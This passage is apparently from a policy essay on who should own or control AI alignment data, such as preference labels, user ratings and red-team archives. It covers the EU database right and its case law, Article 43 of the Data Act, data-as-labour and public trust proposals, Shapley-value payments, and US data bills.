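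Companies can also reduce the bargaining by pooling their data. Ten firms that want to use one another's data need 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2) if each pair negotiates separately, but only ten if each firm signs one agreement with a common pool. For a hundred firms, the numbers are 4,950 and 100. The firms must still agree on common rules and pay someone to run the pool. They need fewer agreements because they deal with a central organisation, which they can set up by contract without any new property right. Adding owners could make a pool harder to build, because each would have to join or give permission.

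### Would ownership lead anyone to collect more data?

The usual reason for granting intellectual property rights is that people will otherwise invest too little in things that others can copy at once, such as novels. Kerber, in *A New (Intellectual) Property Right for Non-Personal Data?* (2016), found no convincing economic case for extending this reasoning to data, mainly because companies did not seem to lack incentives to produce or analyse it. Kim, in *No One's Ownership as the Status Quo and a Possible Way Forward* (2017), makes a related criticism of the proposal's "intervention logic", the reasoning that should lead from a demonstrated problem to a remedy. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE had raised the same point in a 2016 statement, citing respondents to a previous consultation who saw no proof of market failure.

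One explanation is that a lot of machine data costs almost nothing to produce, because it is a by-product of something a company was already doing, as Hugenholtz observes. Kerber thinks this is only part of the explanation. Companies have to install sensors, clean up the results, document where the data came from and sometimes anonymise it. They do this because they can use the data themselves and keep it secret.

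If companies recover the cost of collecting data by keeping it secret, as that argument implies, then access rights that force them to share too freely could reduce the amount they collect. Kerber draws this conclusion too, and leaves open the possibility that some kinds of data are underproduced even though data in general is not.

Alignment data includes at least one plausible candidate. Imagine a small company that pays doctors to compare medical answers and sells the results to AI developers. Its costs are €100,000, and ten customers are willing to pay €15,000 each. If the file leaks after the second sale, the other eight customers pay nothing. With p as the probability of such a leak, the company can expect to earn

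(1 − p) × €150,000 + p × €30,000

With these invented figures, the company covers its costs as long as p is below about 42%. If a leak is more likely than that, it won't hire the doctors.

If a customer breaks its contract by passing a company's data to a rival, the company can already sue the customer. It can also sue the rival under trade secret law if the rival knew, or should have known, that the data came from a breach of confidence. An exclusive right would also let the company sue a rival that acquired the data in good faith, or after it had spread too widely to count as secret. The company would still have to find out that the rival had used the data, which is difficult when the only trace is in the parameters of a trained model.

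Kerber allows that a right to sue third parties might be worth considering if leaks proved to be a serious problem that technical measures couldn't solve, but knew of no evidence of such a problem in 2017. How a company sells its data may also matter. In a study of online data markets, Ma and Veldkamp find that sellers have trouble committing not to sell the same data to more customers later, which weakens their market power. Subscriptions restore that power, but they conclude that consumers are still better off with subscriptions because sellers have more reason to spend money on improving the data.

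An exclusive right would therefore add most for a collector that makes its money by selling copies of its data, can't keep them from spreading, and has no trade secret claim against the people who end up with them. The developer in the warfarin case doesn't fit this description, because it uses the contractor's comparison to improve its own model and never has to let a copy leave its server. The medical labelling company does fit, but the Commission's right wouldn't have covered its data, because a doctor's judgement isn't machine-generated.

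The studies that Kerber reviewed also mention more ordinary obstacles to trading data, including weak demand, incompatible formats, uncertainty about prices and a shortage of skilled staff. Buyers also worry about the quality of the data. Kerber cites the legal scholar Michael Mattioli's suggestion that the law might grant a right in data to encourage people to disclose how they collected and prepared it. Granting a right in exchange for disclosure would suit preference data rather well, since buyers need to know what instructions the raters had. The Commission's proposed right required neither disclosure nor the substantial investment that the EU's existing database right requires.

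### Why incumbents might have gained

The Commission wanted to strengthen customers' position against manufacturers, but a customer who owns a right can sign it away. Kerber expects this to happen wherever one side has much more market power or knows much more than the other. The driver would probably have signed away any right in the assistant's answers on the first day by tapping "accept" on the car's screen.

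Zech replies that courts should check such terms for fairness, including in contracts between businesses. That would help if judges had a clear idea of what a fair division of data looks like, but Kerber doubts that they do and fears that the result would be either uncertainty or too much interference. Consumer, competition and data protection law already deal with many of these imbalances without a new property right.

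A developer that collected its customers' rights would have gained the power to sue third parties over data it already possessed. Henderson and Lemley consider bans on competing models weak partly because the text that chatbots produce probably has no copyright, but the Commission's right was designed for data that no human had made. If a court had treated the developer as the producer of its model's answers, the ban on competing models could have become enforceable against everyone. The code-only limit would have done little to protect rivals, because training on a text means copying and analysing the file.

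Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* objects more broadly that property rights in data reinforce existing monopolies. One possible reply is that ownership lets a customer take business to a competitor of the manufacturer, as in the tractor example. That works only if the customer can get the data. A right to forbid the manufacturer from using the data might give the farmer some bargaining power, but it doesn't transfer the data to anyone else.

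Hugenholtz also objects on intellectual property grounds. Copyright protects an author's expression and leaves the facts for everyone to use. A right in raw data would cut into that freedom and, in Hugenholtz's view, restrict competition and scientific research. A post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2017) adds that it would create an "undergrowth of rights" and weaken the incentives that intellectual property is meant to provide. The proposal's distinction between code and information was meant to avoid these problems, and it would have protected someone who repeated an observation independently. The distinction helps less with a particular car's readings on a particular day, or with a conversation that took place once, because nobody can record them again.

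### Rights to use without a right to exclude

Some proposals would have given the user a right in the data without the power to forbid others from using it. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Data ownership in the context of the European data economy* (2017) proposed a new right in data, which Zech discusses as an example of non-exclusive property. Its holder could use the data, demand the access needed to do so, and sell this entitlement. A car owner could sell it to a data analyst, who would then claim a usable copy of the data from the carmaker. The carmaker could keep using the data.

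This would solve the problem of the locked server and give owners who know nothing about data analysis something to sell. Zech objects to calling it ownership, because the word suggests a power to exclude, and wonders whether a transferable access right would achieve the same result more simply.

The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, a German research institute, wanted an access right that the user of a device could not give up. If the driver can sell a right to the assistant's data, the developer, who writes the contract, can make the sale a condition of using the assistant. If the right can't be waived, the driver keeps it even after clicking "accept", but can't trade it for anything.

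Other bodies also moved the discussion from ownership to access. The French Digital Council's *The Free Flow of Data in the European Union* (2017) argued that data becomes valuable when people combine it with other data, so the law should encourage exchange. A study for the European consumer organisation BEUC (2018) recommended looking into access laws, preferably for one sector at a time.

Ownership can also be split into parts. Kerber (2021) recommends thinking of a "bundle of rights" that legislators can assign to different people, depending on the industry and the technology. In December 2022, China adopted a similar policy, which sets aside the question of who owns data and distinguishes the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to trade commercially in data products. In the warfarin case, the developer might hold the logs, a hospital might have the right to analyse them, and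 a testing company might sell a set of medical test questions based on the results.

The Chinese division is more realistic than a single owner for data that several parties helped to make, but it does not settle the hardest question, which is whether the developer may refuse the hospital and whether the driver has any say. The policy guides later rules but does not itself give companies a property right they can enforce against third parties. A rise in data sales would be weak evidence that the approach works, because Chinese companies could already trade data by contract and the market might have grown anyway. A better test would compare similar companies with and without the new rights to see whether the companies with those rights collected or shared data that the others did not.

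## What the EU database right shows about exclusive rights in data

The EU has had an exclusive right in collections of data since 1996, and the United States has never adopted one. This difference is the closest thing there is to a real trial of property in data, although nobody designed it as an experiment. The European Parliament and Council created the right in *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996), usually called the Database Directive. Lawyers call it a "sui generis" right, Latin for "of its own kind", because it is separate from copyright.

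Before 1996, EU countries disagreed about whether copyright protected collections that took a lot of work but no creativity, such as telephone directories. Britain protected them if the compiler had put in enough labour, while most of the continent required originality. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) cites evidence from that period that Britain was well ahead of other member countries in producing databases. The EU adopted the stricter test for copyright and created the database right for the collections that failed it. It also hoped to help European producers catch up with American ones.

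### How the right works

The Directive defines a database as a collection of independent items, arranged systematically, that people can look up one at a time. An archive of conversation logs would probably qualify, because each log makes sense on its own and staff can retrieve it by date or model version.

To get the right, the maker must show a substantial investment of money, time or effort in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Presenting means arranging the contents so people can find things. The threshold for "substantial" isn't high, and Germany's highest civil court once accepted €4,000. The maker is whoever takes the initiative and the financial risk. The Directive excludes subcontractors, so neither the contractor who compared two answers about warfarin nor a labelling firm that simply carried out the developer's order would get the right.

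The maker can forbid others to extract or re-utilise the whole database or a substantial part of it. Extraction means transferring the contents to another medium, even temporarily, so a rival that downloads a file of preference data to its training server has extracted it even if it later deletes the file. Re-utilisation means making the contents available to the public, such as by posting them online. Training a model on the file probably isn't re-utilisation unless the model can reproduce large parts of it.

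National courts have set the threshold for a substantial part at between 20% and 50% of the database. A smaller part can qualify if a large share of the maker's investment went into it, but its value to the person who took it is irrelevant. The maker can also object to someone who repeatedly takes small parts that add up to a substantial one.

The right doesn't cover the facts themselves, and anyone may collect the same data independently. Its exceptions originally covered little more than teaching, non-commercial research and public security. In 2019 the EU added compulsory exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. These help only people who have lawful access to a database, which the hospital locked out of the developer's server doesn't have.

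Protection lasts fifteen years from the first of January after the maker completes the database. If a company finishes a file of comparisons in March 2026, its right runs until January 2042. If the company first publishes the file in 2035, the right runs until January 2051 instead. A substantial new investment in the contents starts a new term for the resulting database, and a thorough recheck may be enough. The maker has to prove the investment, but an archive that grows every day could stay protected indefinitely.

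Only makers and owners based in the EU qualify for the right. A company must be formed under a member country's law and have its registered office, head office or main place of business in the EU. If it has only its registered office there, its operations must have a genuine, continuing link with the EU economy. These rules exclude the American parent companies that hold much of the world's alignment data, though a European subsidiary might qualify if it bore the risk of building the archive.

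### Creating data doesn't count

The organisers of English and Scottish football draw up a list of about 2,000 matches each season. Betting companies in Finland, Sweden and Greece used the lists without a licence, and Fixtures Marketing, which licensed them for the leagues, sued. In *Fixtures Marketing v OPAP* (2004), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that a fixture list was a database but held that the leagues had not made the kind of investment the right protects. Investment in obtaining a database's contents counts only if it goes into finding and collecting material that already exists. The leagues had created the material by deciding who would play whom and when, and writing down those decisions took no particular effort.

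On the same day, the court ruled on a dispute between the British Horseracing Board, which organised racing in Britain, and the bookmaker William Hill, which showed race details on its betting site. Nobody disputed that the Board had a protected database. But the court found that William Hill hadn't taken a substantial part of it, because the Board had created the details when it set the times and the runners (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2004). The Board's checks on owners and jockeys also counted as creating the data, because they took place before a horse went on the list.

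A company that creates its own data can still get the right, but it must show a substantial investment in collecting, checking or arranging that data, separate from the cost of creating it.

The court reasoned that the EU wanted to encourage systems for storing and processing existing information. Leagues would produce fixture lists without a legal incentive. The ruling also prevented some monopolies, because data that a company creates often has no other source. If a league owned its fixtures, nobody could gather them elsewhere.

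The distinction is harder to apply when someone records an event. A sensor on a car measures an outside temperature that already exists, but it creates a new reading. By 2018, the Court of Justice had not decided whether recording counts as obtaining. An English court held in 2013 that a football league had the right in live match data, such as goals and fouls, after investing heavily in collecting it. German sports organisations reported that they couldn't claim similar data.

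The same data can also be protected when one company holds it but not when another does. Derclaye and Husovec's *Sui Generis Database Protection 2.0* gives the example of an airline's list of flight connections. The airline has no right in the list because it created the flights, but a company that buys the list may have made a qualifying investment. An outsider can't tell from the data alone whether it is protected.

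Failing the test can help a data holder. The maker of a published database covered by the right can't use a contract to stop lawful users from reusing small parts of it. In a 2015 case involving the airline Ryanair, the Court of Justice held that this safeguard doesn't apply to databases that neither copyright nor the database right protects. A developer whose archive has neither protection can still keep it on a locked server, and has more freedom to restrict its use by contract.

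### When copying harms the maker

For years the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted extraction and re-utilisation broadly. It changed course in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021). CV-Online ran a website of job advertisements. Melons ran a search engine that copied and indexed several such sites, showed basic details of each job and linked to the original advertisement.

The court held that Melons was extracting and re-utilising the database, but that CV-Online could forbid this only if it threatened CV-Online's chance of recovering its investment through the normal running of the site. The court wanted a fair balance between that interest and the interest of users and competitors in getting information and building new products from it. It noted that search engines like Melons's help people find information and compare offers. It left the Latvian court to decide whether Melons had put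 the recovery of CV-Online's investment at risk.

It is still uncertain how much weight users' interests carry. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Access to information and competition concerns* (2021) interprets the judgment as allowing a new and better product unless the risk to the database maker's investment outweighs the product's benefits. The court's final answer, however, mentions only the risk to the investment, so a useful product that bankrupts the maker could presumably still infringe.

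Suppose the company that sells doctors' comparisons of medical answers is based in the EU and has the database right. A developer that copies the whole file instead of paying €15,000 for it clearly threatens the company's income. A university that copies it to measure how often chatbots give dangerous advice, and publishes only the error rates, threatens that income less, unless universities are among the company's main customers. So after *CV-Online*, the right is somewhat weaker than a plain power to refuse copying.

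### Two evaluations and "no proven impact"

The Directive asks the Commission for a report every three years. The first evaluation came in 2005 and the second in 2018.

The European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005) used an online survey of the European database industry, with a sample of 101, and counts from the Gale Directory of Databases, the largest such directory. The number of EU-based entries in the directory rose from 3,092 in 1998 to 4,085 in 2001, then fell to 3,095 in 2004. The Commission concluded that the right had "no proven impact" on the production of databases.

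The 2018 evaluation drew on 113 replies to a public consultation, a separate survey with 171 responses, 19 expert interviews and a workshop. The Commission also updated the directory counts. Between 2002 and 2004, Europe's share of entries had fallen from 33% to 24% while the American share rose from 62% to 72%, and the ratio stayed fairly stable after that. In 2013 the directory listed 4,684 databases published in Europe and 14,604 in the United States. The Commission again found no proven impact and cautioned that the evidence was limited.

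These counts can't show that the right had no effect, because nobody knows how many databases Europe would have produced without it. The directory counts a small list and an enormous archive as one entry each, so companies could have invested more without adding entries. The 1998 baseline is also imperfect, because countries had until January of that year to put the Directive into national law and some took until 2001.

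Still, the figures count against the view that the database industry depends on the right. European entries fell before the court narrowed the right in November 2004, so the rulings can't explain the decline. The end of the dot-com boom might explain part of it, but that should have hurt American producers too, and their share grew. The American industry is much larger without any such right, although the size of its home market and the wide use of English could account for that.

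In the Commission's consultation, 50.8% of database owners agreed that the right encouraged investment or the production of databases. But in the separate survey, most database makers said the Directive hadn't influenced their own decisions to collect data, set up a database or check its contents. Makers had good reason to exaggerate the right's importance, which makes this answer more credible.

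The Commission didn't find much harm either. It saw no significant case in which the right had blocked access to data, and users worried more about prices and contract terms. But it thought the 2004 rulings might partly explain this, so the finding offers little reassurance about a broader right. The evidence also comes mainly from publishers and other companies that sell access to databases, whereas an AI developer may keep its preference data for its own use.

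### Why the EU kept it

Database owners value the right mostly as a remedy for misuse. Unlike a contract, it applies to strangers who scrape the database (copy it automatically from a website). In the public consultation for the 2018 evaluation, 48% of makers named greater legal clarity as a benefit. Owners also argued that common rules across the EU made contracts cheaper. These are real advantages for a company that has to publish its data to sell it, but they don't show that the company would have collected less data without the right.

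In 2005 the Commission considered repealing the right but expected considerable resistance from the industry. The research behind the 2018 evaluation, quoted in the campaign group Communia's *Database Directive Study*, found no evidence that the right had a positive effect and suggested that the Commission might consider abolishing it. The researchers also warned that abolition could cost more than keeping the right, since every member country would have to change its law and the EU would then have to harmonise national rules against copying by competitors.

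Communia wanted the EU to repeal the database right or, failing that, to make registration compulsory. Registration would at least let outsiders see which databases the right covers, and companies that didn't need the right probably wouldn't apply. According to *Please share nicely* (van Eechoud, 2021), the Commission's copyright officials preferred to leave the right unchanged, while the officials responsible for public-sector information gradually weakened it in their own area.

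The right's survival is therefore weak evidence that it works. It does suggest that the EU should be cautious about creating a similar right in alignment data as an experiment, because the companies that benefit will defend it even if no evidence emerges that it works.

### Article 43 of the Data Act

Under Article 43 of the EU's 2023 Data Act, the database right doesn't apply to data obtained from or generated by a connected product or related service that the Act covers. Because this covers both obtained and generated data, a carmaker can't claim the right by arguing that its sensors obtain temperatures instead of creating them.

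The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment* (2022), written by outside researchers, compared several options for machine-generated data. One was to extend the database right to it, which might have encouraged companies to publish more. Another was to replace the right with lighter protection against unfair copying, similar to trade secret law. The researchers didn't think the right was yet a serious obstacle to sharing data, but they worried that companies would exploit its uncertain scope as machine-generated data became more valuable, including for AI. Most of the people they surveyed expected that excluding this data from the right would make the law clearer.

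Article 43 is therefore mainly a precaution. It stops a manufacturer from claiming a database right to refuse a request for access, but it doesn't itself give anyone access to data.

The Data Act may not reach the warfarin log, because it covers a voice assistant's data only where the user is interacting with the product or a related service. A driver's request to turn up the heating falls within the Act, but a question about ibuprofen may not, because it has nothing to do with the car. The developer's archive would contain both kinds of exchange. Researchers noted in 2022 that such mixed databases were common in some industries, and it isn't clear how far the database right still applies to them.

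### Applying the test to alignment data

The football and racing cases give a rough idea of how the test would apply to alignment data, assuming the maker is based in the EU and leaving Article 43 aside.

| Collection | Where most of the investment lies | What else might earn protection |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels made to order | Creating, on the usual reading | Checking the finished file |
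| Preference labels bought ready-made | Obtaining | Checking and organising them after purchase |
| Store of user ratings | Running the service that produces them | Filtering out fake ratings, linking ratings to logs |
| Red-team archive | Creating, if testers write the attacks | Collecting attacks from elsewhere, retesting them |
| Public incident database | Obtaining | Checking reports and classifying them |

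The contractor's choice between two answers about warfarin did not exist until the developer asked for it, which suggests that the data was created. The contractor had never seen the two answers before, so it is harder to argue here than with an opinion poll that the developer merely recorded an existing preference.

Checking the labels could still qualify the file for the right. Suppose the medical labelling company spends €100,000, of which €80,000 goes to doctors for their judgements, €12,000 to a later check of the finished file, and €8,000 to making it searchable. On the strict reading, only the €20,000 spent on checking and searchability counts, but that is five times what the German court accepted. If three doctors vote before the company records a label, however, their votes probably count as creating the data, like the checks on jockeys. A rival that copied only the raw, unchecked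 choices might not have taken a substantial part of the file.

A developer that buys the finished file has a simpler claim, because the purchase could count as obtaining existing material. The developer might then hold an exclusive right that the company paying the doctors never had. Derclaye and Husovec's airline example supports this reading, but they say only that a purchase "could qualify".

User ratings are harder to classify. The driver created the thumbs-down, so the developer can argue that it collected something from somebody else, much as CV-Online collected advertisements from employers. In that case, though, the Court of Justice assumed that the database qualified and left the Latvian court to check whether it did. The counterargument is that ratings are a by-product of running an assistant, and the European Commission reads the 2004 rulings as generally excluding by-products.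 The developer would have a stronger claim based on what it spends to remove fake ratings and match the real ones to conversations.

With red-team records, the outcome depends on where the attacks came from. The developer's testers wrote the fifty rephrasings of the driver's question, which looks like creation. If staff had gathered fifty attacks from public forums, that would have been obtaining existing material. A tester might object that the team only found a weakness that was already in the model. This resembles the unresolved question about sensor readings, except that the team also had to invent the wording that exposed the weakness.

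Retesting old attacks on each new model might count as verification and could start a new fifteen-year term of protection. But retesting also creates new results, and no court has ruled on how to divide the cost between verifying old data and creating new data. The right would be a poor safeguard in any case, because someone who copies only the most dangerous attack from an archive of ten thousand has probably not taken a substantial part, however valuable that attack is.

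A public incident database has the strongest claim to the database right. Its staff search existing news reports, court files and complaints for incidents, then check and classify them, which is close to the work the EU wanted to encourage in 1996. The carmaker's claim to its own near-miss file is less certain, because its staff write new reports as well as collecting the driver's complaint.

A power to forbid copying also seems least useful for incident data, since other developers need to learn from the failures. Van Eechoud explains that under a 2019 EU law on open data, public bodies may not use the database right to prevent or restrict the re-use of information the law covers. A private European group that compiled incident reports could still object to wholesale copying, but after *CV-Online* it would have to show that the copying threatened its chance of recovering its investment.

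## Ownership by users and annotators, or by a trust acting for them

The EU database right belongs to whoever pays for a collection of data, not to the people who supply its questions and judgements. Some economists and AI researchers want those people to control the data or earn money from it, individually or through a trust.

### Data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that technology companies treat user data as capital, as if the companies had created it just by watching people. In their view, this ignores users' work, gives users less reason to contribute, and divides the gains unequally. They propose that companies treat data at least partly as labour and pay for it. Lanier and Weyl, two of the co-authors, suggest in a piece for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, that such work could provide income and a sense of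 meaning if many traditional occupations disappear.

The paper predicts resistance from companies with monopsony power, which means they face so little competition as buyers that they can hold down the price. A thumbs-down is an extreme case because feedback on one developer's model is worth less to a rival training a different one. The driver who asked about ibuprofen therefore has only one likely buyer for that feedback.

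People who are paid for their work don't usually own what they produce. The contractor who compared the two answers about warfarin already earns money for producing data, under a contract that transfers any rights in it. Treating the driver's thumbs-down as labour would mean the driver gets paid, but could leave the developer with every other power over the record.

Jones and Tonetti would go further and make consumers the owners, because a consumer can gain by selling the same data to several firms. But the driver can't sell the data without a copy, and only the developer has one.

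### A public trust that licenses training data

In a trust, trustees manage an asset for somebody else's benefit. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust that would hold AI training data for the public. It would copy text and images from the web, take in user data and annotators' feedback, and license all of this to commercial developers for a share of their revenue.

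The trust would put the money into funds, such as grants for artists, rather than pay people for each record, much as Canada redistributes a levy on cassettes and CDs. Chan and colleagues prefer this partly because a few records rarely affect how well a model performs, so one person who threatens to withhold data has almost no bargaining power.

Developers would have little reason to pay if they could quietly collect the same data themselves. Chan and colleagues think a ban on copying the web is infeasible, so they propose checks on developers who commit to using only the trust's data:

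- The trust hides secret pairs of inputs and outputs in the data. A model trained on it should give the secret output when the trust enters the matching input.
- The developer hands over saved copies of the model from different points in training. The trust repeats some of the steps between them to see whether its data produces the same result.
- The trust compares the model that the developer releases with the one it checked.

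They admit that no version of the second check had a formal guarantee of security, and that the third may fail if only the developer has the final weights. A law could require developers to take part, or the trust could award a label like Fair Trade. The label would work only if enough customers cared about it to cover the developer's extra costs.

### What carries over from web text to feedback

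The case for paying people is weaker for feedback than for web text. A blogger receives nothing when a developer copies their blog, whereas the contractor was paid and the driver got a service, even if its answer was wrong. But a fee may not cover everything the worker loses. Chan and colleagues point to programmers whose work trains coding models that could replace them.

The trust would also need another way to obtain the data, because it can't copy the driver's log from a private server. Chan and colleagues suggest that labelling platforms could let annotators place their work in the trust. Users could transfer their data voluntarily, though Chan and colleagues worry that few would. Alternatively, the government could order companies to hand over the data.

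A government order would give the trust a lot of leverage, since rivals can't find private feedback elsewhere. But the trust would need a constant supply of new feedback, because old comparisons become less useful as models change. Chan and colleagues propose bringing users' ratings of a released model under the trust as well, and repeating the checks when the developer trains on them. That could delay fixing a dangerous answer about warfarin.

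AI systems can also do some of the rating. Chan and colleagues cite research in which adding a model's feedback gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than human feedback alone. They concede that the trust would lose bargaining power if human data became less important.

The part of the proposal most useful for alignment doesn't depend on royalties. Chan and colleagues want the trust to fund safety data, including comparisons used to make models less harmful, and to publish it without the usual restrictions. Developers have some reason to leave the cost of producing this data to others, because safer AI benefits people who never paid for it. Open publication would suit doctors' comparisons of medical answers, but not working attacks on models.

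### What an annotator's judgement is for

An annotator's claim to control a label may depend on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons, called extension, evidence and authority. The paper is about choosing annotators and using their answers, but each reason also has implications for who should control the labels.

Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and favoured annotators who agreed with them. Designers may overrule an annotator who guesses their preferences wrongly. Under this model, the developer has a good claim to control the labels, owes the annotator fair pay, and keeps full responsibility for the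 result.

Under the evidence model, annotators supply something the designers don't already know, which could be a fact or a community's view of what is offensive. Coyne puts questions about medication dosage in this category, and the warfarin comparison belongs there too. A pharmacist's answer should therefore count for more than an untrained contractor's, though that doesn't mean the pharmacist owns the fact that the two drugs interact. The evidence model supports access better than ownership, because outsiders can check a developer's conclusion only if they can see the individual labels, including those that disagree.

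Under the authority model, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and suggests using the model for politically controversial questions, such as whether an assistant should take a stance or decline to answer. The group must be representative or randomly chosen, and the developer probably has to agree to be bound by its decisions. If the developer can secretly delete or reweight the votes, it hasn't given up much power. An outside body could hold the records, or the developer could at least publish the totals.

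None of the models gives an individual annotator a strong claim to own a label. Even under the authority model, a single annotator has no authority, and selling a label would be rather like selling a vote. The authority model fits a trust better than private ownership.

Coyne recommends different models for different questions, so one set of comparisons might need several rules. Coyne thinks designers' property rights matter for style, so the developer could decide whether the car's assistant sounds cheerful. The developer would have less reason to keep pharmacists' judgements of the same answers to itself.

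Coyne also warns against "responsibility laundering", in which a company claims to defer to experts or the public but makes the real decisions itself. A trust that cannot refuse a developer could be used in the same way.

### What is one record worth?

If a hypothetical developer with a billion users set aside $100 million for them, each would receive ten cents, and sending the payment could cost more than that. Even $10 billion would come to only $10 each.

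Equal shares also ignore how much each person contributed. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a standard way to divide a joint gain. It imagines people joining a project one at a time and credits each with the value they add on arrival. It then averages that credit over every possible order:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(B with i) − v(B)]

Here n is the number of people, B is the group that joined before person i, v is the value a group can produce, and the sum covers all n! orders.

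Suppose two drivers independently report the same wrong answer from an AI assistant about warfarin, and a pharmacist supplies the correct one. Repairing the assistant is worth $900. The developer needs the pharmacist's correction and either driver's report, but having both reports adds nothing.

The three could join in six orders. In four of them, at least one driver joins before the pharmacist, so the pharmacist makes the repair possible and gets credit for the $900. In the other two, the pharmacist joins first and the next driver gets the credit, once for each driver. The pharmacist's Shapley value is therefore $600 (4/6 × $900), and each driver's is $150 (1/6 × $900).

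If only one driver had reported the problem, the driver and the pharmacist would have received $450 each. With a hundred interchangeable drivers, the pharmacist's share rises to about $891 and each driver's falls to about nine cents. The method pays more for scarce contributions, which suits alignment data fairly well because unusual failures are valuable.

It is much harder to apply to a real model. Twenty records can form more than a million groups, and an exact calculation would in principle require training a model on each. Researchers can estimate the values by sampling, but they still have to decide what v measures. If it measures revenue, a report that prevents a serious injury could be assigned a value of zero.

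Payment could also make the data worse. If a thumbs-down earned ten cents, some people would tap it for the money, and the developer would have to pay somebody to remove the false complaints.

### Other people's data and withdrawal after training

A user's data often reveals something about other people. Chan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Viljoen's example of a person who shares genetic data and thereby reveals relatives' risk of disease. Similarly, the driver might ask about a husband's warfarin instead of their own. If the driver owned the log, they could sell the husband's medical information without asking him.

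The same problem can arise through statistical inference. If enough people on warfarin sell their conversations, a developer may learn to recognise the questions such patients ask, and could then guess that another user takes the drug even if that user never sold anything. As more people agree to sell, refusing protects less privacy, which weakens each person's bargaining position. Giving everyone mentioned in a log a veto would protect them better, but it would bring back the problem of too many owners.

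Owners can usually change their minds about how their property will be used, but deleting the driver's log doesn't remove its effect on a trained model. The developer could retrain the model without the log, at great expense. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trust could require developers to remove the influence of individual records, though they note that methods for doing this were still being developed. A trust could also track which companies had licensed the log, so the driver wouldn't have to find them all. When removal is impractical, a continuing royalty would at least pay people for as long as the developer uses what the model learned from their data.

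### Bargaining as a group

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggest a "data labor movement" as one answer to the weakness of individual users. A data union could negotiate for its members and withhold their data if the developer refused its terms. In the warfarin example, a hundred drivers acting separately receive about $9 between them. If a union could withhold all their reports, it would count as one indispensable supplier, with a Shapley value of $450. The extra money would come from the pharmacist's share, however, because the example doesn't include the developer's profit. A union would also need real control over its members' data, which users currently lack.

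Flight attendants at Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt American carrier, tested collective bargaining over data in 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *'Adding insult to injury'* that Google won an auction for the company's internal records with a bid of $10 million, beating a $7.5 million bid from the AI recruiting company Mercor. The records included about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. Google's bid comes to less than two cents a message, even if the spreadsheets, software code and other records are valued at nothing.

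The flight attendants' union asked for confidentiality but didn't try to stop the sale. According to Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, the company agreed to exclude health information, drug test results and disciplinary records, and to let an independent assessor chosen with the union review the anonymised data. The judge approved the sale in November.

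Workplace emails aren't alignment data as such, but the case suggests that a group can win conditions that no individual could. It gives less reason to expect pay, which wasn't among the concessions Smalley describes. The flight attendants also had a union before the dispute began, while a chatbot's users mostly don't know one another.

Competition law is another obstacle, because independent sellers who jointly set a price can break US antitrust rules. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill that would exempt musicians who negotiate collectively with AI companies. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the White House has asked Congress to consider similar protection for copyright holders in general. Neither proposal would clearly help people who rate answers or type questions, because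 copyright rarely protects what these people produce.

Developers could instead concentrate payments on scarce expertise. The $100 million that would give a billion users ten cents each could buy a million expert judgements at $100 apiece. This fits Coyne's evidence model and avoids setting a price for every conversation. Ordinary users would get nothing, though, and experts would still need users' reports to learn which mistakes occur in practice.

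### Bills that would give people claims over their data

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* on July 21, 2025. It would let people sue anyone who uses their "covered data" without their express prior consent. Covered data includes personally identifiable information, according to PolicySoup's online summary of the bill, *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, Hawley's office also describes the bill as a ban on training with copyrighted works.

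Under the bill, a successful claimant would receive the greatest of the actual loss, three times the profit from the data, or $1,000. Courts could add punitive damages and order the company to stop. The bill would also void agreements that prevent users from suing as a group. Because of the $1,000 minimum, users wouldn't have to prove what one log is worth, and if a million of them won that amount, the developer would owe $1 billion.

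Consent would not be valid if a company made it a condition of service and used the data for more than the service reasonably needed. The company would also have to name, in a notice separate from its terms of service, any third party receiving the data. Tapping "accept" on the car's screen would probably not let the developer train on the driver's question.

This resembles property because the driver could refuse permission to anyone, including companies the driver had never dealt with. But the bill wouldn't give the driver a copy of the log. Consent is the only defence it sets out, so a hospital that searched identifiable logs for dangerous medical advice might need permission from every user.

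The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Giella still listed it as a proposal in late November 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Steptoe's tracker includes several related bills, none of which had moved past introduction by August 3, 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| People-First Chatbot Act | Require adults' consent before training on their chats, ban training on minors' chats, let users see and delete stored logs, and ban the sale of logs | Consent and access |
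| Senior Chatbot Protection Act | Require consent before training on user information | Consent |
| SOUL Act | Give US citizens an exclusive right in their likeness until 50 years after death | Property, but not in feedback |
| TRAIN Act | Let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer trained on their work | Access to information |

The People-First Chatbot Act is the closest fit for conversation logs. It would let the driver see the record, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not, and it would do so without creating a market in logs.

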